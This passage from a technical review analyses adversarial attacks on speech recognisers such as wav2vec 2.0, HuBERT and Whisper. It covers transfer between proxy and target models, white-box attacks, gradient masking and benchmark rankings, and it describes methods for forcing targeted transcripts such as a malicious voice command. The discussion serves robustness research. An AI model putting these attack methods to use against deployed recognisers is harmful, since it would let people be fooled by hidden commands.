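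Olivier and colleagues acknowledge that strong speech recognisers are probably better proxies than weak ones, but still conclude that transfer requires pretraining in both the proxy and the target. Their evidence about the proxy doesn't support this, because a model as weak as their scratch-trained ones would probably have been a poor proxy whether or not it was pretrained.

The main experiment included accurate recognisers without self-supervised pretraining. Three of them had a WER of 2.3–3.5% on clean speech, and the attack made them output only 6–7% of the attacker's words correctly. Increasing the noise from 30 dB to 22 dB raised the success rate on the pretrained models by a median of 10 points, but lowered it on these three to about 1–2%. Olivier and colleagues see this as a structural difference that a stronger attack can't overcome. However, these recognisers also have different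 architectures, and they served only as targets. A clean test of the proxy's pretraining requires an accurate model built like wav2vec 2.0 but trained from scratch, and neither experiment included one.

### What else the models have in common

Most of the pretrained models in these experiments learned from audiobooks, so shared training audio may contribute to their common weaknesses, but it can't be enough on its own to cause them. The models trained from scratch on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech resisted the attack.

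Olivier and colleagues attacked a model that they describe as pretrained only on Common Voice, using perturbations from the three pretrained proxies in the first table. The success rate was 27–57%, about as high as on the audiobook models, so an audiobook proxy can partly fool a model pretrained on different speech. The 57% is surprising, though, because it came from the 60,000-hour wav2vec 2.0 Large, which had a lower success rate on all its other targets, including those pretrained on audiobooks. Inherited weights would produce this pattern, but the Common Voice model, as described, has none.

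As a proxy, the Common Voice model scored only 8–12% on the other pretrained models. This could be because it learned from different audio, had little transcribed LibriSpeech to learn from, or had a WER of 7.7% on LibriSpeech. The experiment can't separate these causes. The decline from 960 hours to 1 hour in the previous table is equally ambiguous, because a proxy with fewer transcribed hours is less accurate and shares less labelled data with its targets.

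Shared architecture is another possible cause. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) suggests that attacks may transfer more easily between models with similar structures and parameters. Abdullah and colleagues identified six factors that affect targeted transfer: the five changes to their small digit recogniser described earlier, and the type of input.

One experiment tested whether the type of input affects transfer by training the recogniser on pictures of handwritten digits instead of recordings. Each picture was flattened into 16,384 numbers, close to the 16,000 samples in a one-second recording, and the rest of the design stayed the same. Transfer fell from 42% to 19%. Images are therefore not inherently easier to attack this way, although flattening separates neighbouring pixels, which makes these pictures unusual input.

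In the ablation, all six factors are the same for the models with and without pretraining, so they can't explain why only one group is vulnerable. They could help explain why attacks made on one scratch-trained model score 19–23% on the other, far more than they score on pretrained models. Those scores are close to chance and may mean only that the attack garbled the transcript, but they are a reason to be careful about calling pretraining necessary. The six factors could also partly explain why the accurate recognisers in the main experiment, whose designs differ from wav2vec 2.0, resisted the attack.

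Evidence from Whisper also suggests that a shared design isn't enough for attacks to transfer. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes short audio segments that stop a Whisper model from transcribing whatever follows them. A segment learned on one Whisper model doesn't necessarily transfer to another. But a segment that has to work on every recording is a different kind of attack from a perturbation computed for one sentence.

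How the attacker computes the perturbation also matters. A 2021 survey, *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, argues that it may matter more than the similarity of the models. Its example is CommanderSong, which added random noise during optimisation to make its perturbations more robust. Those perturbations then worked on iFlytek's recogniser. The *SoK* survey discussed earlier attributes the same success to inherited weights.

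Olivier and colleagues' results partly support both sides. When they switched off dropout, the attack converged faster on the proxy but no longer transferred to another pretrained model, judging by the loss on one example. With dropout on, the attack still didn't transfer to a model trained from scratch. A robust perturbation seems to be necessary for this attack to transfer, but it doesn't make up for differences between the models.

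Finally, self-supervised pretraining isn't one uniform treatment. data2vec Base has the same size as wav2vec 2.0 Base, learned from the same 960 hours with and without transcripts, and is slightly more accurate. It is nevertheless a much worse proxy:

| Target | Proxy: wav2vec 2.0 Base | Proxy: data2vec Base |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 960 hours | 44.6% | 16.8% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 60,000 hours | 29.2% | 13.7% |
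| HuBERT Large | 23.8% | 14.9% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 26.6% | 17.5% |
| data2vec Large | 28.7% | 25.0% |

data2vec Base scores below 20% on four of the five targets, and wav2vec 2.0 Base is the better proxy even for attacking data2vec Large. Pretraining and high accuracy together are thus not enough to make a good proxy. The training objective may be responsible, although one model of each kind is too few to be sure.

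### Do precise targets transfer worse?

Olivier and colleagues ran two smaller experiments to test the idea that more precise targets are harder to transfer.

In the first, they attacked classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. An ordinary targeted attack tries to control which class the classifier ranks as most likely, but this one tried to control the top k classes and their order. With k = 3, for instance, the attack might have to make the classifier rank "car" first, "bird" second and "frog" third for a picture of an airplane. They computed perturbations for 256 pictures on one network, ResNet-18, and tested them on a larger one, ResNet-50.

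Success on ResNet-18 stayed above 95% for every k. On ResNet-50, it was above 30% at k = 1 and fell towards 10%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes, as k grew. A larger k doesn't automatically lower the score, because the score is the share of ranks with the right class and doesn't require every rank to be correct. The drop therefore means that each rank transfers less well.

But the decline may have a simpler cause than a shortage of shared features, which is that the target probabilities get closer together as k increases. With k = 1, the attack aims to give the chosen class all of the probability for each picture. With k = 3, the targets might be 55%, 28% and 17%, so the second and third classes are only 11 points apart. A slight difference between the two networks could swap those classes, even if both use the same features. The experiment makes the target more precise and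 the margins smaller at the same time, so it can't show which of the two reduces transfer.

The other experiment made a speech attack less precise. Olivier and colleagues trained five small recognisers with the same design on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed. The attack had to add "But" to the beginning of the correct transcript and change nothing else. They used 93 sentences that didn't already begin with "But", and a perturbation at 30 dB.

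The attack succeeded on 96–100% of the sentences against the recogniser it was computed on. Across the 20 pairs of different recognisers, its success rate averaged 18% and ranged from 11% to 28%. Success required only that the transcript begin with "But". A recogniser would rarely add that word by accident, so most of the successes between different recognisers are probably genuine transfer.

Olivier and colleagues compare the 18% with the zero that *SoK* reported for whole sentences on DeepSpeech, but the two results differ in recogniser as well as target. The small recognisers are Conformers, which combine convolutions with a transformer, while DeepSpeech has recurrent layers. This difference could matter, because Abdullah and colleagues had found that replacing a recurrent layer with a convolutional one more than doubled transfer. A whole-sentence attack on the same five Conformers would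 have separated the two effects. *SoK* offers better evidence that the target affects transfer, because it used the same model throughout and found that attacks transferred better when the target was one of the recogniser's own likely transcripts.

None of the five Conformers had self-supervised pretraining, so the "But" experiment also shows that some targeted transfer happens without it. This fits the hypothesis, which predicts that pretraining matters most when the target is a long, specific sentence.

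### Do pretrained models learn the same features?

Olivier and colleagues didn't measure how many features their models share. They say that verifying the overlap would be difficult and offer a general justification instead, so the central claim remains a conjecture.

There is some evidence that a recogniser has many features it can use. Deng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Time Shuffle*, cut each speech sound into three pieces and shuffled the pieces within that sound. This made the speech unintelligible to people, but the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser rose only from 2% to 20%. They also estimated which parts of the audio contributed most to the output. In the examples they show, these parts changed after shuffling, but the output stayed correct. Different sets of features can therefore support the same transcript, though this doesn't show that two recognisers trained from scratch use different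 sets.

The claim about pretraining is plausible but overstated. In the five-second recording, the transcript has about 70 characters drawn from thirty possible symbols, so it contains at most about 340 bits of information. A HuBERT model that predicts one of 500 groups for each of the 250 vectors has targets containing up to about 2,240 bits, more than six times as much. That gives the encoder more to learn, but nine bits per 20 milliseconds is far from a complete description of the sound. wav2vec 2.0 only has to distinguish the right vector from others in the same recording, so its training objective does little to encourage learning anything that stays constant throughout.

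The number of shared features also can't explain the ablation results by itself. That number is the same in both directions, but perturbations computed on HuBERT Large score 69% on data2vec Large, while those computed on data2vec score 30% on HuBERT. HuBERT may use a wider range of features. An attack on HuBERT would then have to change most of the features that data2vec uses, while an attack on data2vec would leave many of HuBERT's features unchanged. If more pretraining data also widens this range, that would explain why the wav2vec 2.0 Large model pretrained on 60,000 hours is a better proxy than the 960-hour version for four of the five other pretrained models fine-tuned on 960 hours. By the same reasoning, the 60,000-hour model should be harder to attack, but the results are mixed. Attacks on it score lower than attacks on the 960-hour version when the proxy is wav2vec 2.0 Base or either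 data2vec model, and higher when the proxy is either HuBERT model.

One way to measure the overlap directly is to compare the models' representations. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) does this for language models by measuring how often two models agree on which prompts are nearest to a given prompt. It proposes that attacks transfer more readily between models that agree more often.

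Similar representations aren't necessary for transfer, however. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) shows this with pairs of networks that compute the same function in different ways. Suppose that one network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its representation of the input and w its output weights. A second network rotates both by a matrix Q:

(Qw) · (Qφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

The two networks give the same output for every input, so any perturbation of the input changes both outputs equally. Yet their representations may point in completely different directions, and adding the same vector to both will generally have different effects. For audio attacks, it is therefore better to compare how the models respond to changes in the waveform than to compare their representations directly.

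Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, come closest to doing this for speech. They study encoders that convert speech into input for language models, using an untargeted attack that shifts the representations of several encoders at once, including HuBERT and Whisper's encoder. For 30 recordings, they compared the encoders' gradients with respect to the audio and extracted the direction the gradients had most in common. A perturbation in that direction alone gave HuBERT a WER of 155%. The full attack gave 192%, and what remained after removing the shared direction gave 26%.

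This suggests that different speech encoders are sensitive to some of the same changes in the audio. But HuBERT's own gradient helped determine the shared direction, so we would expect that direction to raise HuBERT's error rate even if the encoders had no sensitivities in common. A better test would compute the direction without HuBERT's gradient and then apply it to HuBERT.

The full attack did work on recognisers that Zhang, Mi and colleagues hadn't used to compute it. At an SNR of about 16 dB on English speech, it raised the WER of seven such systems from 2–4% to 20–64%, while random noise of similar strength left them all below 7%. This attack should need much less overlap than a targeted attack at 30 dB, because it doesn't have to produce a chosen sentence and its perturbation is larger, at about 15% of the speech's amplitude.

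The results also give no reason to think that the shared directions come from self-supervised pretraining, because Whisper's encoder contributes to them without having had any. Zhang, Mi and colleagues suggest that the encoders have similar internal structures and similar spectrogram inputs, though HuBERT takes the waveform directly. They didn't test whether attacks transfer better between encoders whose gradients align more closely. Making that comparison for models with and without self-supervised pretraining, at equal accuracy, would test the hypothesis of Olivier and colleagues much more directly than their ablation does.

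## Which models are easier to fool with full access

An attacker who has all of a recogniser's weights doesn't need a similar model as a proxy. A transferred attack is limited by the cosine between the proxy's gradient and the target's. With full access, that cosine is 1, and only the length of the target's gradient matters.

A model can therefore resist direct attacks well and transferred attacks badly, or the reverse. Suppose recogniser A has a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the proxy's gradient, while recogniser B has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.1. For the same ε, a direct attack does twice as much damage to B as to A, but a transferred attack does three times as much damage to A as to B.

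Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT barely affected Whisper in *Hearing the Unspoken*, but perturbations computed on Whisper itself work well. The fine-tuned models that Nafez and colleagues defended also mostly withstand attacks computed on the base model, but not attacks from someone who has the fine-tuned weights. Nafez and colleagues attribute this to the general difficulty of white-box defence, meaning defence against attackers with full access to the model. They compare their results with those on ImageNet, a much-studied collection of photographs, where the best robust classifiers they cite correctly classify 77.0% of clean images and 57.7% of attacked ones.

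### Pretrained and supervised recognisers

wav2vec 2.0 looks more like A. In their 2022 comparison of seven recognisers, Olivier and Raj found that targeted attacks partly transferred between wav2vec 2.0 models and hardly at all between supervised ones. When they attacked each model directly, wav2vec 2.0 was no easier to fool than the supervised transformers.

The targeted attack ran for 5,000 rounds on each of 100 LibriSpeech recordings. It began with a loose limit on the size of the perturbation and tightened the limit whenever the model produced the attacker's sentence. The SNR it reached therefore indicates how quiet a successful perturbation could be.

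They also ran an untargeted genetic attack, which uses no gradients. It keeps a population of perturbed recordings, scores each by the model's loss on the correct transcript, and breeds new candidates from the most damaging ones. The attack ran for 2,000 rounds at an average of 20 dB.

| Recogniser | Clean WER | Targeted attack: success rate | Targeted attack: SNR | WER under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
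| Recurrent, text decoder | 5.0% | 66% | 14 dB | 25.5% |
| Recurrent, CTC | 6.2% | 91% | 23 dB | 24.3% |
| Transformer, text decoder | 4.1% | 100% | 37 dB | 21.6% |
| Transformer, CTC | 5.9% | 100% | 40 dB | 20.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 100 hours | 6.3% | 100% | 35 dB | 13.2% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 960 hours | 3.5% | 100% | 35 dB | 16.6% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, 960 hours | 2.9% | 100% | 32 dB | 11.1% |

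There is no evidence here that self-supervised pretraining makes direct attacks easier. The targeted attack succeeded on every recording for both wav2vec 2.0 and the supervised transformers, but it needed slightly more noise on wav2vec 2.0 (1.8–2.5% of the speech's amplitude) than on the transformers (1.0–1.4%). The genetic attack also did the least damage to wav2vec 2.0.

The supervised models with text decoders output word pieces from a vocabulary of 5,000, whereas wav2vec 2.0 outputs single letters. A sentence takes fewer word pieces than letters, so an attacker has fewer outputs to force. This could explain why a fainter perturbation was enough to fool the supervised models, and the result therefore doesn't show that pretraining protects a recogniser.

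The genetic attack is also far too weak to reveal the worst case. At 20 dB SNR, the 960-hour Base model had a WER of 16.6% under the genetic attack and 96.4% under the displacement attack, which does not use the transcript.

Comparing pretrained models with the wav2vec 2.0 models trained from scratch in the later ablation also can't show whether pretraining makes models easier to fool. Direct targeted attacks worked almost perfectly on the models trained from scratch, so pretrained models could hardly do worse.

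### Whisper under direct attack

Whisper handles background noise unusually well, and Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, tested whether it also resists adversarial perturbations. They ran 200 steps of untargeted projected gradient descent on 75 LibriSpeech recordings. For comparison, they also attacked a supervised transformer from the open-source toolkit SpeechBrain, trained only on LibriSpeech. The table gives the word error rate for this model and three of the multilingual Whisper models.

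| Model | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | Attack, 40 dB | Attack, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |
| Whisper Tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper Small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper Large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |

Whisper Large has a word error rate of 32.6% when white noise as loud as the speech is added, and 34.1% when an adversarial perturbation with a ten-thousandth of that noise's energy is added instead.

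Whisper Small and the SpeechBrain model do almost equally badly under attack, although Whisper Small does much better in white noise. Olivier and Raj conclude that training on a huge and varied collection of audio doesn't make Whisper more robust to untargeted attacks. Their conclusion is fair for models of similar size, but it is based on only one supervised comparison model and they didn't test wav2vec 2.0. Whisper Large does clearly better than either model under attack, perhaps because it is a better recogniser or because 200 rounds are too few for so large a network.

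Their targeted attack had to make Whisper output "OK Google, browse to evil.com". The standard version struggled, mainly because the first token of the output was hard to change. Olivier and Raj therefore gave that token more weight in the loss:

L = [ (1 + λ)ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ ] / (n + λ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on token i of the target sentence, and λ is 1, which doubles the first token's weight. The first token probably matters so much because Whisper conditions each token on the text so far. The loss on later tokens is computed as if the earlier ones were correct, so the average loss can be low even when the actual output starts with the wrong word and continues from there.

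With this change, the attack produced the exact sentence for 76–100% of recordings on the English-only models and 53–82% on the multilingual ones. It succeeded every time on the SpeechBrain model. With only 17 recordings, chance would produce the difference between multilingual Small (9 successes) and Large (14) about one time in seven. Olivier and Raj say they counted only successes above 30 dB, but the average for Large was 26.6 dB, so some of the perturbations must have been louder than the 30 dB limit allows.

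Multilingual Whisper also has a weak point that an English wav2vec 2.0 recogniser lacks. Unless the user specifies a language, the model identifies it before transcribing. An attacker can target that step alone, and a comparison that attacks only the transcript would miss this weakness. Thirty attack rounds at 45 dB raised Whisper Medium's WER above 100% on Armenian and Lithuanian, though it rose less on English and Italian. Adding the same perturbation to every recording, at about 40 dB, raised WER by 20 to 40 points across the languages tested.

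### The Speech Robust Bench ranking

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, testing recognisers on 114 kinds of difficult audio, from echo to accented speech. It includes two kinds of untargeted white-box attack. One computes a separate perturbation for each recording by projected gradient descent, using each model's own training loss. The other computes a single perturbation on a set of development recordings and adds it to all the test recordings.

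The table shows how many points each condition adds to a model's WER. The column for ordinary corruptions gives more weight to errors on mildly degraded audio. The attack columns average results at noise levels of 40, 30, 20 and 10 dB. A dash means there is no separate figure.

| English recogniser | Ordinary corruptions | One perturbation for all recordings | Separate perturbations: overall | LibriSpeech only | TED talks only |
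|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 42.4 | 16.6 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 17.9 |
| HuBERT XLarge | 33.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 | 54.4 | 19.1 |
| Whisper Large v2 | 13.0 | 6.2 | 53.6 | 43.6 | 63.6 |
| Canary 1B | 17.5 | 14.8 | 61.7 | 61.7 | – |
| Parakeet 1.1B, transducer | 15.0 | 10.9 | 69.1 | – | – |
| Parakeet 1.1B, CTC | 15.9 | 8.4 | 71.2 | – | – |
| Whisper Base | 33.6 | 2.7 | 88.5 | 96.7 | 80.3 |

Canary and Parakeet are supervised recognisers from Nvidia, and a transducer is a kind of output layer suited to live transcription.

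Shah and colleagues conclude that wav2vec 2.0 models are the most robust to attack, and wav2vec 2.0 Large does have the lowest overall figure for separate perturbations. Whisper Large, Canary and Parakeet all degrade more under these attacks, although they handle ordinary corruptions far better. This is the clearest evidence that robustness to noise is different from robustness to attack.

The lead of wav2vec 2.0 over Whisper comes entirely from the TED talks. On LibriSpeech the two models are nearly level, and the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 Large, which learned from 60,000 hours of speech, is considerably worse than either, at 58.0 points. Canary has an attack figure only for LibriSpeech, so its overall score leaves out the TED talks, where wav2vec 2.0 did so well.

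When an attacker uses a single perturbation for all recordings, wav2vec 2.0 Large has the worst score in the table and Whisper Base has the best. A defender's choice of model depends on whether they expect the attacker to prepare one noise clip in advance or compute a perturbation for each recording.

The Spanish results don't support a simple ranking either. The separate perturbations raise the WER of a large multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model by 71.0 points and that of Whisper Large by 65.0. The smallest increase, 33.8 points, is for a wav2vec 2.0 Base model whose WER on clean speech was already 25.7%, more than four times Whisper Large's.

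### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

A successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but a failure doesn't rule one out because the search may have missed it. Measured robustness could therefore be due to a strong model or a weak attack.

The simplest cause is too few attack rounds, and the number needed can vary between models. Shah and colleagues don't say how many they used. In the 2022 tests, a perturbation at 35 dB added 43.7 points to Whisper Large's WER. The benchmark's figure on the same corpus is 43.6, although three of its four noise levels are louder than 35 dB. The recordings and exact model versions differ, but a well-run attack with up to 300 times the energy should raise WER further.

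Gradients can also mislead the attacker. Suppose a system rounds every audio sample to the nearest 0.01 before transcribing it. A tiny change to a sample of 0.004 leaves the rounded value at zero, so the gradient is zero and gives gradient descent no direction to move in. But raising the sample to 0.006 changes the rounded value to 0.01. The system is as easy to fool as before, but its gradients no longer show which changes would fool it. Researchers call this gradient masking, or gradient obfuscation.

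Neural audio codecs have a similar effect because they compress speech by replacing vectors with entries from fixed codebooks. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) placed codecs in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. It used ordinary gradient descent and attacks adapted to the codec, one of which replaces the hard choice of a codebook entry with a smooth mixture of entries while computing the perturbation. wav2vec 2.0's own codebooks don't have this effect because the model uses them only to set targets during pretraining.

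Randomness can hide gradients too. Olivier and Raj added Gaussian noise to each recording before Whisper Base transcribed it. This cut the WER under a 35 dB attack from 90.3% to 35.6%, but raised the clean WER from 3.4% to 9.6%. Because the noise changes on every pass, so does the gradient, and a careful attacker would average the gradient over many passes. Olivier and Raj don't say whether their attack did this, so the protection may be weaker than it looks.

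Depth alone can mask a network's gradients, even if the network has no defence. Olivier and Raj suggest this may be one reason why recognisers with text decoders seemed harder to attack than CTC recognisers in their comparison of seven models. The recurrent model with a text decoder looks the most robust of the seven under the targeted attack, which uses gradients, but the least robust under the genetic attack, which doesn't. The two attacks have different goals, so this doesn't prove that the model's gradients are masked, but the targeted result alone would have been a poor guide to its robustness.

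*Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training* (2020) applies three standard checks for masking:

- A direct attack should do more damage than a transferred one.
- An attack with many rounds should do more damage than one with a single round.
- Accuracy should fall towards zero as the attacker's budget grows.

The benchmark's wav2vec 2.0 results on TED talks look suspicious by the last of these. wav2vec 2.0 Large starts with a WER of 16.5%, and the attack adds an average of 17.9 points over the four noise levels. A WER of 100% at 10 dB would alone have added 83.5/4, or 20.9 points, to that average. The attack therefore fell short of 100% at 10 dB, even with full access to the model and a perturbation a third as strong as the speech.

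Wav2vec 2.0 Base starts with a WER of 18.8% on the talks, and the attack adds an average of 19.9 points across the four levels, or 79.6 in total. If louder attacks do at least as much damage as quieter ones, the increase at 20 dB is at most half that total, so the WER at 20 dB is at most 58.6%. The displacement attack did much more damage than that at the same SNR on audiobook speech, which these models transcribe far more accurately when there is no attack.

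It is hard to see why talks should be so much safer from attack than audiobooks. MMS-1B, a larger recogniser built on the wav2vec 2.0 method, doesn't show this pattern, with an increase of 53.1 points on the talks and 44.6 on LibriSpeech. Shah and colleagues note the difference between the two datasets but don't explain it. The attack probably worked poorly on the talks for models fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. If so, wav2vec 2.0's first place is mostly an artefact of the weak attack.

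### CTC outputs and text decoders

Shah and colleagues also found that, as a group, CTC models withstood attacks better than models with text decoders. Olivier and Raj had found the reverse, and so did *Hear No Evil* (2022), which trained recognisers with a CTC output, a text decoder, or both. Its CTC-only recogniser was significantly more vulnerable than its decoder-only one. The suggested reason is that CTC models put nearly all their confidence in narrow peaks, which an attacker can exploit to produce overconfident wrong scores.

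The smaller experiments are better evidence on this point because they keep more of the recogniser the same. The benchmark's CTC group consists largely of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models, which also differ from Whisper and Canary in training data, input and size. The two Parakeet models are more closely matched and almost equally vulnerable, with increases of 71.2 points for the CTC model and 69.1 for the transducer. CTC's apparent advantage probably comes from the particular models in the group, and may be partly due to the doubtful results on TED talks.

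A decoder can also look robust because the attacker has chosen the wrong loss, as the trouble with Whisper's first token shows. Some recognisers have both a CTC output and a decoder, and *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (2020) computes perturbations through the loss of either one or both at once. *Hear No Evil* found that training with both outputs and then transcribing without the CTC output improved robustness. But an attacker with all the weights could still compute gradients through the unused output, so a test of such a model should include that attack.

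### What a fair comparison would fix

Because models differ in their clean error rates, their ranking under the same attack can depend on whether they are compared by final WER or by the increase from clean speech. Under Olivier and Raj's genetic attack, wav2vec 2.0 Large has a lower final WER than the Base model fine-tuned on 100 hours (11.1% against 13.2%) but a larger increase (8.2 points against 6.9). One remedy is to use only recordings that every model transcribes correctly, after standardising the text in the same way for all of them. This excludes hard recordings, so the full results should also be reported.

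The noise budget has to be equal for each recording, and results should be reported separately at each SNR. Averaging results from 40 to 10 dB mixes perturbations that few people would notice with obvious ones. It can also make a model that fails only at 10 dB look similar to one that partly fails at every level. Testing random noise at the same SNR would show how much of the damage comes from the loudness of the noise.

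The number of rounds, however, should depend on the model. Each attack should use the loss that works best on that architecture and run until more rounds and new starting points stop helping. The tester should then add gradient-free and transferred attacks and score each recording by the worst result from any attack, since a real attacker would choose the most effective method.

Mousavi and colleagues come close to this standard for classification tasks. They used the full test sets and four attacks, including projected gradient descent with an adaptive step size and an attack that hides the perturbation where people are least likely to hear it. But they compare defences only within each encoder and don't rank wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM against each other, because the three differ in both training objective and data.

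Any such ranking would apply only to small perturbations added to the waveform. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) instead alters the features that a self-supervised encoder extracts from the speech, then uses a neural vocoder to turn them back into sound. It remained effective against Whisper models in almost all the defended settings tested, including adversarial training.

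## Why attacks on these encoders do not carry over to Whisper

Perturbations computed on wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT hardly affect Whisper. The reason is still unclear because Whisper differs from these models in so many ways. An attacker can, however, ruin Whisper's transcripts by computing the perturbations on Whisper itself, since its weights are also public.

### The test on Whisper Small

The evidence comes from *Hearing the Unspoken*, whose attack adds three seconds of noise to live speech at 20 dB. Xie and colleagues computed perturbations on self-supervised recognisers, then transcribed the perturbed recordings with Whisper Small. They tried four variants of the attack, each with 12 combinations of opening audio and delay.

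| Perturbation | Computed on | Average WER on Whisper Small |
|---|---|---|
| Generator with predicted text | wav2vec 2.0 | 4.37% |
| Generator with predicted text | HuBERT | 4.39% |
| Generator with the actual upcoming words | wav2vec 2.0 | 4.47% |
| One fixed perturbation for all recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | 4.58% |

Whisper's WER on the clean recordings was 3.9–4.2%, so the average increase is between a third and a half of a percentage point. The highest of the 48 results was 5.31%. In all 48, the median WER within the three perturbed seconds was 0%, so Whisper transcribed that stretch perfectly in at least half of the recordings. On HuBERT, the first variant gave a median of 12.5–55.6% for the same stretch. The Whisper comparison doesn't include white noise, so even the small increase may not be due to the shape of the perturbations.

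Changing the text, the proxy or the method made no difference, so Xie and colleagues conclude that Whisper's architecture prevents the attacks from transferring. But they trained all four variants against self-supervised CTC recognisers, one recogniser at a time. They acknowledge that an attack computed on several kinds of model together might have worked better.

### When an attack misses

A transferred attack can fail because the target's gradient is small, in which case a direct attack would also be difficult. It can also fail because the cosine similarity between the proxy's and target's gradients is low, which means only that the perturbation computed on the proxy was wrong for the target.

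Direct attacks on Whisper Small show that the second reason applies. In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, 50 rounds of ordinary projected gradient descent raised its WER from 4.75% to 61.1%, and a version with momentum raised it to 77.7%. Olivier and Raj's direct attack had reached 61.5% at only 40 dB. The transferred perturbations were much louder. Three seconds at 20 dB in a 15-second recording average about 27 dB, which is twenty times the energy of a 40 dB perturbation.

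Xie and colleagues report that Whisper has "substantial robustness to perturbations crafted against CTC surrogates". The claim holds only for perturbations crafted that way, because the result depends on both the surrogate and Whisper.

### Spectrogram input

One explanation is that Whisper takes a spectrogram as input, while wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT take the raw waveform. The spectrogram leaves out phase (the position of each wave in its cycle) and blends neighbouring frequencies. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT may depend on some of this missing detail, and a perturbation that exploits it would not affect Whisper.

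Most changes to the waveform do reach the spectrogram, however. If the speech has amplitude a at some frequency and the perturbation has amplitude b, their combined energy is

a² + b² + 2ab cos φ

where φ is the difference in phase. When b is a tenth of a, the energy stays between 0.81a² and 1.21a², a change of less than 1 dB. When b equals a, the energy can be anything from 0 to 4a². This can happen in a quiet band even if the perturbation is 20 dB below the speech overall, and the logarithm gives relative changes in quiet bands as much weight as those in loud ones.

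*Beyond Waveform Robustness* tested transfer in the other direction, from Whisper Small to CTC recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. Most attacks that add noise to the waveform again transferred poorly. This suggests that missing detail in the spectrogram is not the whole explanation. If it were, attacks should transfer more easily in this direction, because a perturbation that fools Whisper has to change the spectrogram and therefore the waveform too.

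The attack that alters WavLM's features and turns them back into sound did transfer, with a WER of 39.8% on HuBERT and 42.1% on wav2vec 2.0. It may work on these models because it perturbs the features of a related self-supervised encoder. Attacks can therefore sometimes transfer between Whisper and these encoders, but the result doesn't show which difference between them makes transfer difficult.

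### A decoder that uses context

Whisper's decoder is also a language model, so it may get a word right from context when the sound is damaged. Three damaged seconds in an otherwise clean recording leave plenty of context. Xie and colleagues add that Whisper's encoder covers 30 seconds, so it can use the clean audio on either side of the damage. But the encoder's use of surrounding audio can't explain the difference, because the transformers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT draw on the whole recording too.

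A text decoder doesn't stop every untargeted attack. Olivier and Raj computed one on a CTC recogniser, and it worked at full strength on a model with the same encoder and a text decoder. Whisper's decoder learned from far more text than that model's decoder, so it may be better at correcting the errors an attack causes.

Some models without a text decoder also resist transferred attacks. Olivier and colleagues tested four models that had no self-supervised pretraining, including M-CTC, a CTC recogniser that has no text decoder and learned partly from machine-generated transcripts. Their targeted attack failed almost completely on all four, and their untargeted attack was only partly effective. Whisper's decoder also cannot explain why attacks computed on Whisper fail on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which have no decoder.

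Comparing how far the transferred perturbations and white noise move Whisper's encoder output would help show where the attack fails. If the perturbations move it much further than noise does, while the transcript stays correct, the decoder is probably compensating for the change. If they move it no further than noise, the attack has failed before the decoder.

### Training on transcripts

Xie and colleagues also suggest that training on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio gave Whisper representations that withstand local distortions better than self-supervised ones. If this is meant to cover distortions in general, it is hard to reconcile with the direct attacks on Whisper. It is more plausible that Whisper merely learned to use different features, so a perturbation designed for wav2vec 2.0 mostly changes features that Whisper does not use.

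The ablation by Olivier and colleagues supports the weaker version. Removing only the self-supervised pretraining, while keeping the waveform input and CTC output, reduced the success of targeted attacks from pretrained proxies to below chance. A difference in training can therefore block targeted transfer even without a spectrogram or a decoder.

An untargeted attack can transfer between models that have much less in common than a targeted attack requires, though, so the same difference in training might not block it. The models in the ablation also learned from only 960 hours of speech, so they are a poor guide to the effect of Whisper's 680,000 hours.

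### The missing controls

wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT differ from Whisper in input, output and training all at once. Seven explanations therefore fit the result equally well: any one of the differences alone, any two together, or all three. Testing both encoders doesn't narrow this down, because they are alike in all three respects. The last three rows of this table are controls that would help:

| Recogniser | Input | Output | Encoder's training |
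|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 or HuBERT | Waveform | CTC | Self-supervised, then transcripts |
| Whisper | Spectrogram | Text decoder | Transcripts |
| Self-supervised encoder with spectrogram input | Spectrogram | CTC | Self-supervised, then transcripts |
| Whisper's encoder with a CTC output | Spectrogram | CTC | Transcripts |
| wav2vec 2.0 trained without self-supervision | Waveform | CTC | Transcripts |

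If attacks from wav2vec 2.0 worked on a self-supervised encoder with spectrogram input, the input alone couldn't explain Whisper's resistance. If Whisper's encoder still resisted them with a CTC output, the decoder wouldn't be necessary for that resistance. This second control needs fairly little training, because the developer can freeze the encoder and train only a new output layer. The third control would need far more transcribed audio than the 960 hours in the ablation, because low accuracy could otherwise confound the result.

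Each control also needs a direct attack at the same SNR, to check that the model can be attacked successfully, and a test in which the perturbation covers the whole recording. Even then, the training audio would differ, because wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained mainly on audiobooks and Whisper was trained on internet recordings.

### Attacking Whisper's encoder inside other systems

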